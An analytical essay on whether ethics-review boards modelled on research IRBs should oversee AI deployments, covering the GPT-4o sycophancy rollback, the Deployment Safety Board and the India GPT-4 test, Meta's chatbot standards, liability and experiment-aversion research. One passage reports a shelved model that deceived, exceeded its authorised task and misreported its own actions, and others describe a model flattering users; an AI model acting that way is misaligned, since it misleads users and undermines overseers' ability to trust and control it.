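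OpenAI launched the update, choosing the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not have shown whether the testers were right to be uneasy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and much the same measure had caused the fault.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

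An annual review would almost certainly have missed this update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle. If a board had relied on OpenAI to identify important amendments, the company would probably have reported this one as a minor improvement.

A reviewer who examined the update might have asked why nobody was testing for flattery, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But most of the results were reassuring, so the reviewer might well have approved the release.

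Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to test for flattery, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. These reforms are sensible, but none gave anyone outside the company a say in whether to launch.

### What should reopen review

A deployment board could not examine every update, so it would have to decide in advance which ones to see. For the companion chatbot, the conditions of approval might be:

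| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or a new colour scheme | Keep a record |
| A new underlying model, or training on what users like | Get approval first |
| A new way of contacting users who have been away | Get approval first |
| Opening the app to a new age group or in a new language | Get approval first |
| A test score more than 0.5 percentage points below the approved version's | Hold the update until reviewers decide |
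| An urgent fix for a danger to users | Make the change, then report it |

The condition about test scores is there because a list of changes will miss some combinations, as OpenAI found. The company would run the same tests on every complete version, including tests for flattery and the crisis line.

Whether an update breaks the 0.5-point limit depends on which version the company compares it with. Suppose the crisis line appears in 98.5 percent of the conversations where it should, and each update lowers that figure by 0.2 points. If the company compares each version with the previous one, no update breaks the limit, yet after 26 updates the figure is 93.3 percent. If it compares each version with the one the board approved, the third update breaks the limit. Research boards have a similar problem when doses or the number of participants gradually exceed what the board approved, which some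 of their staff call "protocol creep".

Reports of harm from an AI deployment should not have the faults that made such reports useless to research boards. The company could report each death or serious injury immediately and summarise lesser incidents every month. The summary should state which version of the system was running and how many people used it, so that reviewers can calculate the rate of incidents.

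The company has promised to take the app down if the crisis line fails too often, but that threshold works only if somebody collects enough data to notice when the app crosses it. If 20,000 users each have one conversation about self-harm a year, there will be about 385 a week. Suppose staff read 200 of these each week, and the company withdraws the app if they find eight failures in a week. At the usual failure rate of 1.5 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm roughly once every 20 months, which seems tolerable.

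However, if an update doubled the failure rate to 3 percent, each weekly sample would have only about a 25 percent chance of containing at least eight failures. Over two weeks the chance would be about 44 percent, so the company would probably replace the faulty version before failures reached the limit. If staff read all 385 conversations and set the limit at 12 failures, the chance of catching the fault within two weeks would rise to about 73 percent. The people who set these limits need the same statistical skills as a trial's monitoring committee.

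Ethics boards reviewing AI deployments also need access to usage data, because a company that chooses which figures to show can leave out the worrying ones. A few of the largest developers already give embedded evaluators some access of this kind. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale.

### Cost, privacy and published weights

One objection is that all this would be slow and expensive. A full review at Boston University typically takes 22 days. At that speed, the company would have the next version of the companion chatbot ready before the board finished reviewing the current one. Delay can also be dangerous. OpenAI would have harmed more people if it had needed permission to correct GPT-4o on that Sunday night. An AI board would therefore need an exception for immediate hazards like the Common Rule's.

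Taking an app down can also harm users. Someone who relies on the companion chatbot every night could be badly upset if it vanished without warning, and the most dependent users would probably suffer most. OpenAI avoided a shutdown by returning to an earlier version. A board could require developers to keep a tested version ready, since switching to it would be much less disruptive than a shutdown.

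Privacy is harder to protect. Participants in a trial sign a form explaining who may see their records, but a person confiding in a chatbot may not expect an outside reviewer to read the conversation. The company could provide only totals, such as the number of times the crisis line failed to appear. But totals cover only what somebody thought to count, and in OpenAI's case people talking to the model noticed something the figures had missed. A reasonable compromise would be to use totals for routine monitoring and let a few reviewers, bound by confidentiality, read conversations from users who have agreed to it. Those users might differ from the rest, so the reviewers could still miss problems among the people who value their privacy most.

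None of this works well for a model with openly released weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights, alter the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see most of the conversations or force people to install a safer version. If it withdraws the files, existing copies remain.

One advantage of open release is that outsiders can keep testing the exact version that reviewers approved, because a downloaded copy changes only if its owner changes it. A company can alter a hosted model overnight. But if outsiders find a serious fault in an openly released model, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A board would therefore have to do most of its work before release, perhaps by requiring the developer to host the model for several months first. Some developers would object that this delays researchers who need the weights, including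 those studying the model's safety.

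## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the reviewers

A developer that thinks reviewers have asked for too much can argue with them, but it may also be able to replace them, cut their budget, withhold an unfavorable test result or launch anyway. The reviewers' independence therefore depends on who appoints them, who pays them, what information they can get and whether they can stop a release.

Reviewers can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a regulator could appoint five people to review the companion chatbot and pay them out of taxes, but let them see only the company's summary of its tests. If the crisis line appears in 99 percent of short conversations about self-harm but 70 percent of long ones, and one in ten of these conversations is long, the summary would show an average of 96.1 percent. The reviewers could then approve the app without learning that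 the crisis line is missing from three in ten long conversations.

### Boards inside universities and boards for hire

A university appoints and funds the board that reviews its own researchers, and it receives the grant money if their study goes ahead. Only one board member must come from outside the university. The board is therefore not independent in its appointments or funding, but its refusal of a study is binding.

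Commercial boards have a different conflict of interest, because the people seeking approval pay them. GAO found that the share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent boards rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. The number of independent boards fell over the same period, partly because private-equity firms invested in boards and merged them. The two large companies, WCG and Advarra, each grew out of several older boards.

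Most of the experts GAO consulted saw possible harm in this investment. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, adds that at least one board reported no policies to limit conflicts of interest.

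The conflict of interest comes mainly from repeat business. A client that sends a board 40 studies a year at $5,000 each pays it $200,000. The board may earn the same $5,000 whatever it decides about one dangerous study, but if it refuses that study, the client could take the other 39 elsewhere.

The client can also take a refused study to another board. Boards often disagree, even about identical protocols, so a persistent client has a fair chance of finding a lenient one. If each board has a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous study and the boards judge independently, a client that tries five has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one approval. Mergers leave fewer boards to try, but owners who expect a quick return may press the remaining boards to keep their clients happy.

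Defenders of commercial boards reply that clients choose them because they are faster and more expert. Commercial boards have more experience of reviewing one study on behalf of many hospitals, an arrangement that federal rules now often require. In IFP's rare-disease case, a commercial board would probably have been much faster. A board can be quick because it is well organised, so speed alone does not show that it is lenient.

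There is no good evidence that commercial boards review studies less well than university boards. Nobody can compare them properly without a validated measure of how well boards protect participants, and the 2009 undercover test included only commercial boards.

GAO found that only two of the six independent boards made routine site visits, compared with four of the other five. But those four had only their own institutions to visit, and 11 boards are too few to support a general conclusion.

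Commercial review could be riskier for AI than for drugs, because a few large developers would probably pay most of the fees. A board with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

AI companies have tried several kinds of reviewers, beginning with outside advisers. In 2019 Google announced an eight-person council to advise it on AI, and planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Google employees petitioned against two members, and a third resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier.

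Google's council failed because of a dispute over appointments, before anyone could learn whether its advice was useful. Its members came from outside the company, but Google alone had picked them, and many of its employees did not accept the choice. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a separate committee choose the first members, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, and then letting the board choose their successors.

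Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment, had an ethics board for three years. The company's directors appointed the first members. The board had 11 members and held two formal meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 a year in total, which is probably too little to make a well-paid expert afraid of losing the position. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, did research for the board and drafted its reports.

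In June 2022 Axon announced a plan to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools, without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. They were independent enough to criticise the company in public, but they lacked information about the announcement and had no power to prevent it. Axon halted the project at about the same time, so resigning may have achieved more than advising had, although members can resign only once. Axon later set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of products.

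### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created the closest existing match to deployment review, a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft (2023), the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff recorded in detail how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Their records covered attempts to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

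The board had good access to information, since its members could see far more than an outside adviser normally would. It was weak on appointment and payment because it belonged to the two companies whose releases it reviewed. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 and said the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft's 2022 test of a new version of Bing in India casts doubt on the board's power. In a 2024 New York Times report, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

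A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. But in April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

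Microsoft has confirmed which model it tested, but the claim that the board had not approved the test rests on journalists' sources and documents. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the test lacked approval, according to Windows Central. If these reports are right, one of the two companies that ran the board could ignore it without penalty, so its review was closer to advice than to a research ethics board's veto.

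OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they often lacked the information they needed to question a release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey on why the directors briefly dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023. In winter 2022, Altman had told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell them about the Indian test. Toner said that the directors had not known about the launch of ChatGPT in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024).

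### Employees who approved and employees who refused

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's own legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved a standards document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them.

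The permission was written in the standards these reviewers approved, so they had the information they needed, and they were senior enough to object. We cannot tell whether they were afraid to delay a product, missed the passage in a long document, or thought it acceptable. An outsider with no stake in the product would have had less reason to let it pass, but might also have missed it. It would have helped to have a reviewer who works in child protection read the rules about children.

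A year later, OpenAI's employees found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to launch in October, and on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions.

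This is good evidence that a company will sometimes let its own staff stop a valuable product. It also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o affair, to block launches over problems such as deception. But outsiders do not know how many other models nearly failed, or whether the company would have been as strict if a competitor had been about to release something better. Managers who act on one internal warning can also ignore another. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails showing that some staff were worried about how the company monitored its newest models during testing.

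OpenAI could compare Astra's scores with those of an earlier model, whereas Meta's reviewers had to decide what a chatbot should be allowed to say to a child. Employees may find it easier to stop a launch when they can point to a bad score than when they have only a moral objection.

| Reviewers | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they see | Can they stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
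| University research board | The university | The university | The researchers' plan and reports | Yes |
| Commercial research board | The firm that owns the board | The clients it reviews | The researchers' plan and reports | Yes, but the client may try another board |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon's directors, at first | Axon | What Axon chose to share | No |
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft and OpenAI | Detailed safety records | Doubtful, after the test in India |
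| Meta's reviewers | Meta | Meta | The full standards | Only if managers accept their objection |
| OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | The model and its test results | Only if managers accept their objection |

### Algorithm review boards

Less famous organisations also have internal committees that review AI. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked in organisations that had such a committee, which Hadley and colleagues call an algorithm review board.

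Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and all five were in health care or finance. The other three, at a technology company, a government body and a health care organisation, could only advise. Health care and finance already have strict rules and established ways of managing risk, and ten interviewees said AI review worked best when it became part of an existing system of this kind. An internal board may therefore have more power when its organisation already answers to an outside regulator, though eight boards are too few to be sure.

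The most common difficulty was a tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 interviewees described. Three worried that internal review was vulnerable in an economic downturn. One explained that companies often dismiss the staff who do this work early because they judge employees by how much code they produce. A board with the power to refuse a project can lose that power when the company cuts the board's staff.

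Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, while serving on the other three was part of members' jobs. One interviewee found it hard to get reviews from volunteers on time because they put their main jobs first.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that these boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. The interviews give only weak support for this, because nobody had an agreed measure of success. One finance board counted a lack of public failures as success, but a careless board could achieve that by luck. Hadley and colleagues also sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work, who may think better of review than their coworkers do.

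### Remedies and their drawbacks

All developers could pay into a common fund, so that no single developer could threaten to take its money elsewhere. At ten cents per expected user, the companion company would pay $200,000. The fund would pay reviewers the same salaries whatever they decided. Meta has done something similar on its own by funding its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance. A common fund would weaken each company's influence but not the industry's, because companies could lobby together to shrink the fund if reviewers refused too many products. A per-user fee would also make developers of simple products subsidise the review of complicated ones. Basing the fee on the work involved would avoid this, but it would give reviewers a reason to find more work.

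Clients could not shop for a lenient board if a regulator assigned each product to a board at random and did not allow a second attempt. In the earlier example, a dangerous plan's chance of approval would fall from 67 percent to 20 percent. However, free choice also lets clients leave a slow or incompetent board, and assignment would remove that pressure on boards to do better. Random assignment could also send the companion chatbot to reviewers who know nothing about suicide prevention. The regulator could instead match products to boards with the right expertise, but its officials could then pick a board likely to decide the way they want.

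Fixed terms protect reviewers from dismissal after an unwelcome decision. Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A single longer term would be safer, because a reviewer who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever decides it. Schuett and colleagues would also bar a company from removing members over the substance of their decisions. With a long, protected term, however, a poor reviewer stays for years, and a good one's knowledge of AI may be outdated by the end. Reviewers may also hope for a later job at one of the companies, but a rule against taking one would discourage many of the people who understand the technology best from serving.

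Reviewers could publish their decisions with reasons. Even a public list of approvals would have let OpenAI's directors check whether the joint safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4 or one. Published reasons would also help other developers prepare for review and let outsiders notice inconsistent decisions, but the reasons could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker how to get past a safeguard. If the company decides what to remove, it can hide the most important evidence, so someone outside the company should settle disputes about redactions. Publication might also make reviewers more timid, since the public would see their names on any approval that went wrong.

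None of these four remedies would have stopped Microsoft from running the test in India if it had been willing to ignore the board. To stop it, reviewers would need a veto that somebody else enforces. A company can agree by contract to obey an outside board, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is liability. If the penalty is $1 million and the companion app earns $200,000 a day, the company recovers the money in five days. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept such a contract. A law that let a court block the launch would be stronger, but a mistaken refusal would then do more harm.

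The company should therefore be able to appeal to a court or an independent panel, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the appeal went to the company's own directors, they could overrule the veto, and it would be only advice again.

If only developers can appeal, wrongful approvals go uncorrected. For example, a board might wrongly refuse ten products and wrongly approve ten others. Appeals might then reverse eight of the refusals, but all ten approvals would stand. Reviewers might also approve more products to avoid having their decisions appealed. Letting a public advocate or a child-protection charity appeal against approvals would correct some of this imbalance, but it would add further delay. Competitors might encourage weak appeals to hold up a rival's launch, so the panel would need to be able to reject those within a few days.

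## How a product launch differs from a study

Even a board with secure funding, full information and an enforceable veto might be the wrong body to decide whether the companion chatbot goes on sale. Research boards got their powers because of what happened in studies, and a product launch differs from a study in some ways that strengthen the case for review and some that weaken it.

### Which side of Belmont's line a launch falls on

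The Belmont Report separates research from practice. It defines research much as the Common Rule does, and practice as treatment or other help that someone gives purely for the good of one particular patient or client, with good reason to think it will work. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) calls this a "segregation model". Tom Beauchamp drafted the Belmont Report as the commission's staff philosopher.

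The launch of the companion chatbot fits neither of Belmont's definitions. It isn't research, just as it isn't under the Common Rule. It isn't practice either, because the company designs the app to make money, has never met its users, and can't yet say whether the app will make them less lonely. A doctor who tries something new on a patient doesn't need a board's approval either, but has a professional duty to that patient and can lose a licence for neglecting it. A software company has no such licence and faces fewer restraints overall.

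Belmont says that a doctor who departs from accepted practice is not automatically doing research, but that radically new procedures should be formally studied early to find out whether they are safe and effective. For the companion app, the equivalent would be a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Belmont therefore supports testing a new product early more clearly than it supports requiring a committee to approve its sale.

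### What users choose and what they sign

People who download the companion chatbot want it, and many may benefit. In much research, by contrast, participants bear the risks while most of the benefit goes to other people later. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who defended Facebook's experiment, discusses this mismatch in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, eds., 2018). Research rules address the mismatch by requiring consent and a reasonable balance of risks and benefits. When a company improves a product for the people who already use it, the mismatch is smaller, so there is less need for a committee.

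But companies also learn things that benefit only the company. Meyer describes an experiment by Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars and suspected that gamblers could not tell a slot machine that kept 5 percent of their money from one that kept 7 percent. He put both kinds on the casino floor. Gamblers used them equally often, and the casino's gross profit was 40 percent higher on the machines that kept more. Caesars then set all its machines to 7 percent.

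A user's choice is also weaker evidence of benefit when the user has conflicting wishes. Someone may want to talk to the companion tonight and also want to need it less. A company that learns when its users are loneliest can profit from the first wish in ways that frustrate the second. According to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for new legislation and was published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, leaked documents showed Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The companion's automatic messages might serve the same purpose.

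Consent to a product is usually a contract that the company wrote and almost nobody reads. Meyer suggests a separate, short agreement about the company's research, with a quiz that users must pass before they open an account. This would help, but users who passed still wouldn't know whether they were likely to become dependent. Meyer also points out that companies may fairly offer products on fixed terms, since customers can normally go elsewhere. That argument doesn't cover the people users talk about, which strengthens the case for review.

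### Scale, secrecy and competition

A research board knows the maximum exposure a study allows. The psychologist's 200 volunteers, talking to a chatbot for half an hour on each of 56 evenings, would use it for a total of 5,600 hours. A launch has no fixed sample or end date. If two million people used the companion for half an hour a day, their combined use would reach 5,600 hours in about eight minutes on average.

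Because the app reaches so many more people than the study, finding a fault before release matters more, and review costs less per person protected. A $100,000 review would cost $500 per volunteer in the study but five cents per user of the app. However, a launch also has no fixed protocol, and a product that changes every two weeks soon stops being the one the board approved. Scale is therefore a better argument for continuing supervision than for a single decision before launch.

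Trade secrets make review harder to carry out, but it is just as necessary. If a company keeps its plans from the public, there is more reason to show them to a reviewer who has promised to keep them confidential.

Competition is a stronger objection. If one company waits 60 days for approval while a rival sells a worse app, lonely people will use the rival's, and the review may leave them less safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. This is a good argument against voluntary review but a weaker one against a rule that binds every company selling in the country, although some users would still find foreign apps.

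A research protocol also describes particular procedures, whereas a general model can correct a letter, play a dead relative or advise on medicines. No committee could list all its uses, let alone weigh them. This weakens the case for ethics review of the model itself, but not for review of a particular deployment. A company selling an AI companion knows what the product is for, even if it rents the underlying model.

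### Meyer's argument against reviewing only tests

Meyer objects to another feature of the research model. Suppose a chief executive wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. The executive could send the letter to everyone on a hunch, and nobody would demand informed consent. If the executive instead sent it to a random half of the staff and compared the results, some people would object to an experiment on employees.

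In Meyer's view, the executive is experimenting on the staff either way, and only the comparison would show whether the letter works. Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people are more troubled by the comparison than by imposing an untested policy on everyone. The name comes from the A/B test, in which a company shows version A to some users and version B to others.

Meyer applies the argument to OkCupid, a dating site that advertised a scientific method of matching people. The company did not know whether its matches talked more because they suited each other or because the site had told them that they did. It therefore told some badly matched pairs that they were compatible and some well-matched pairs that they weren't. Its method did predict which pairs would exchange more messages, but whether a pair had been told they were compatible predicted this slightly better. Meyer thinks it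 was more ethical to find this out than to go on selling matches without knowing.

Meyer defends a test only if the added risk is minimal, the people exposed to it stand to benefit from the answer, and full consent would be impractical or likely to spoil the result. A comparison of two crisis messages might meet these conditions, but sending recently suicidal people messages that may deepen their dependence would probably add more than minimal risk.

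### Do people dislike experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he would put up posters, and others that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other and compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

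The pattern also appeared in scenarios about self-driving cars, retirement plans, genetic testing and several other subjects, but not in one about a basic income. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues classified people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy applied to everyone.

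Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that such results can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30 percent of diners can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert is objectionable to 30 percent of them, and so is serving everyone a peanut dessert, but assigning the two at random is objectionable to 60 percent. Researchers should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less. In Dietvorst and colleagues' estimates for seven of the scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the policies people liked less.

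*Critical condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports six studies of corporate experiments in which people who found all the policies acceptable also accepted the test. They think people object to what the companies do in the tests. For example, OkCupid lied to customers about their matches, which would be objectionable even without an experiment.

Meyer's group then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*). In every scenario but self-driving cars, one of five, people rated the test lower on average than the policy they liked less. About 24 percent of participants objected to the test without objecting to either policy. This answers the point about desserts, but opinion was divided, since 37 percent ranked the test best of the three options.

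A larger attempt to repeat the work, with seven studies and 5,200 participants, mostly failed (Mažar, 2023, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*). According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the one exact repetition produced the original result, but six versions with different wording, countries or ways of recruiting people showed no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that these versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some measures still showed the aversion. Both sides could be right if the effect is real but depends heavily on how people hear about the test.

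Disapproval may also have little influence on what people choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent of participants thought a randomised comparison was the most moral way to run it. But when 500 other people were told that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the comparison. So did 67 percent of 75 policy experts. Participants could earn money by using what they learned from the trial, which may have made the comparison more attractive.

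### How review can reward companies for not testing

Meyer's argument about the rules doesn't depend on how the public feels about experiments, because the rules treat a test more strictly than a launch. Suppose the companion's automatic messages make 2 percent of the people who receive them dependent. If the company sends the messages to 10,000 users and compares them with 10,000 others, it harms about 200 people, learns of the problem and drops the feature. If it sends them to all two million users without a test, it harms about 40,000 people and may never learn of the problem.

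If a test needs 60 days of review and a launch needs none, a company in a hurry will skip the test. Meyer predicts that other companies would describe their tests as quality improvement and stop publishing the results, so the public would learn less about what products do.

A deployment board could avoid this by basing its review on the risk to people, regardless of what the company hopes to learn. A small trial should never need more review than a full launch of the same feature. The board could not examine every test, since Google alone was running more than 10,000 a year by 2016.

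Meyer's argument is compatible with either relaxing the rules for tests or tightening them for launches. Meyer favours light review, in which someone less invested in a project examines it first, preferably with help from ethicists and ordinary users.

### What product law already does

Customers have some protections that research subjects lack. The Common Rule does not require anyone to compensate an injured participant. For studies above minimal risk, it requires only that the consent form explain whether compensation is available. But someone injured by a product can sue the maker for a dangerous design or a missing warning. Regulators can also order recalls of goods such as cars and toys, although probably no American agency could order one for an ordinary chatbot.

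Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive or unfair practices without an injured person having to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test is quite close to a research board's weighing of risk and benefit, but the FTC normally applies it after the product is on sale.

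On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, says each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

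A deployment board would want many of the documents requested in an inquiry, but it would read them before the product's release. An inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

### The lawsuits over teenage suicides

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product-liability claims to proceed. Garcia had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the boy's death.

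Character.AI faced other claims over teenage suicides and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged violence against family members. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million to license Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of the company's staff, so the technology will probably outlast the company.

The group wants Congress to give chatbot companies a statutory duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to take precautions against harms they could reasonably foresee, test their products for child safety and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests now. Courts already expect reasonable care in many situations, but a statute would establish that chatbot companies owe it to children and specify how to demonstrate it.

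A duty of care is a compromise between lawsuits and prior approval. A company would have to look for dangers before launch but would not need anyone's permission to go ahead. If it wrongly decided that its precautions were good enough, a court would correct the mistake only after someone had been hurt.

### When liability is enough

Liability has advantages over a committee. It doesn't delay harmless products, and it gives the company, which usually knows most about the product, a reason to make it safer. If a company expected to pay for all the harm it caused, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it would prevent.

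Companies rarely expect to pay for all the harm their products cause. Suppose a better age check would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm. If only one in five injured people could win in court, the better check would save the company $2 million in damages, so keeping the existing one would be cheaper. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to worry about damages it could never pay.

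Some harms are impossible to prove one person at a time. If 30,000 of the companion's users would have become severely depressed anyway, and the app raises the number to 45,000, it has caused 15,000 of the cases, or one in three. A civil court generally asks whether the product more likely than not caused a particular person's illness. The chance is only one in three for each of the 45,000, so they could all lose in court.

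A randomised comparison could reveal the extra 15,000, but lawyers might then use its results against the company. Liability, like badly designed research rules, can therefore discourage a company from testing. Outsiders can't easily do the testing instead because, as Belli (2026) notes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, only the user and the company see a conversation. Requiring companies to run tests and publish the results would reduce this disincentive.

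Liability also works badly for harms too small to be worth a lawsuit, even if millions of people suffer them, and for harms that money cannot repair, such as the death of a child.

These failures justify some action before release, but it need not be approval by an ethics committee. Belli points to European food law, which defines what is safe, makes the seller responsible for meeting the standard, and has public authorities take samples and audit. That works well when people can agree on a standard in advance, as they can for bacteria in milk. Such a standard, like a limit set by a legislature, would suit the crisis line better than it would suit dependence.

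### Four releases

The differences between a launch and a study matter more for some products than for others:

| Release | What matters most | Can the law repair the harm later? | Most suitable check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling aid | Users see each suggestion and can reject it | Usually, and most harm is trivial | The company's own tests |
| Companion chatbot | Users choose it, but it may exploit that choice, and it affects children and outsiders | Often not | Ethics review, with a small first release |
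| Hiring screen | Employers choose it, while applicants bear the risk | Only if applicants discover the harm | An outside audit for unequal treatment |
| Frontier model | It has countless uses, and a disaster could be irreversible | Not after a catastrophe | Specialist safety tests and a public authority's decision |

Scale alone is a poor reason for review. The spelling aid may have more users than the other three products together, but even a hundred million misplaced commas would do less harm than one serious injury.

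The companion chatbot has most in common with a risky study. Nobody knows how it will affect its users, some of whom are vulnerable, and the hardest questions are about what risk is reasonable for them. An ethics committee can help answer those questions if it also sees test results.

The applicants' lack of choice matters most with the hiring screen. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone that it treated other people better. But an auditor can send the screen pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age or sex, and count how often the results differ. That would protect applicants better than a committee reading the vendor's plan. Ethical questions remain, such as whether to penalise employment gaps, which are often due to caring for children, but a legislature or regulator could answer many of them once, for all employers.

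Releasing the frontier model is least like running a study. Reviewers can't weigh all its uses, and its worst possible harms could exceed anything its developer could pay for. Testing whether it could help someone build a weapon requires specialists with access to the model. The decision about how much risk of catastrophe to accept affects everyone, including people in other countries, and a committee modelled on a university's research board has no special right to make it. If another company later turns the same model into a companion for lonely people, that release raises questions that an ethics committee is better placed to consider.
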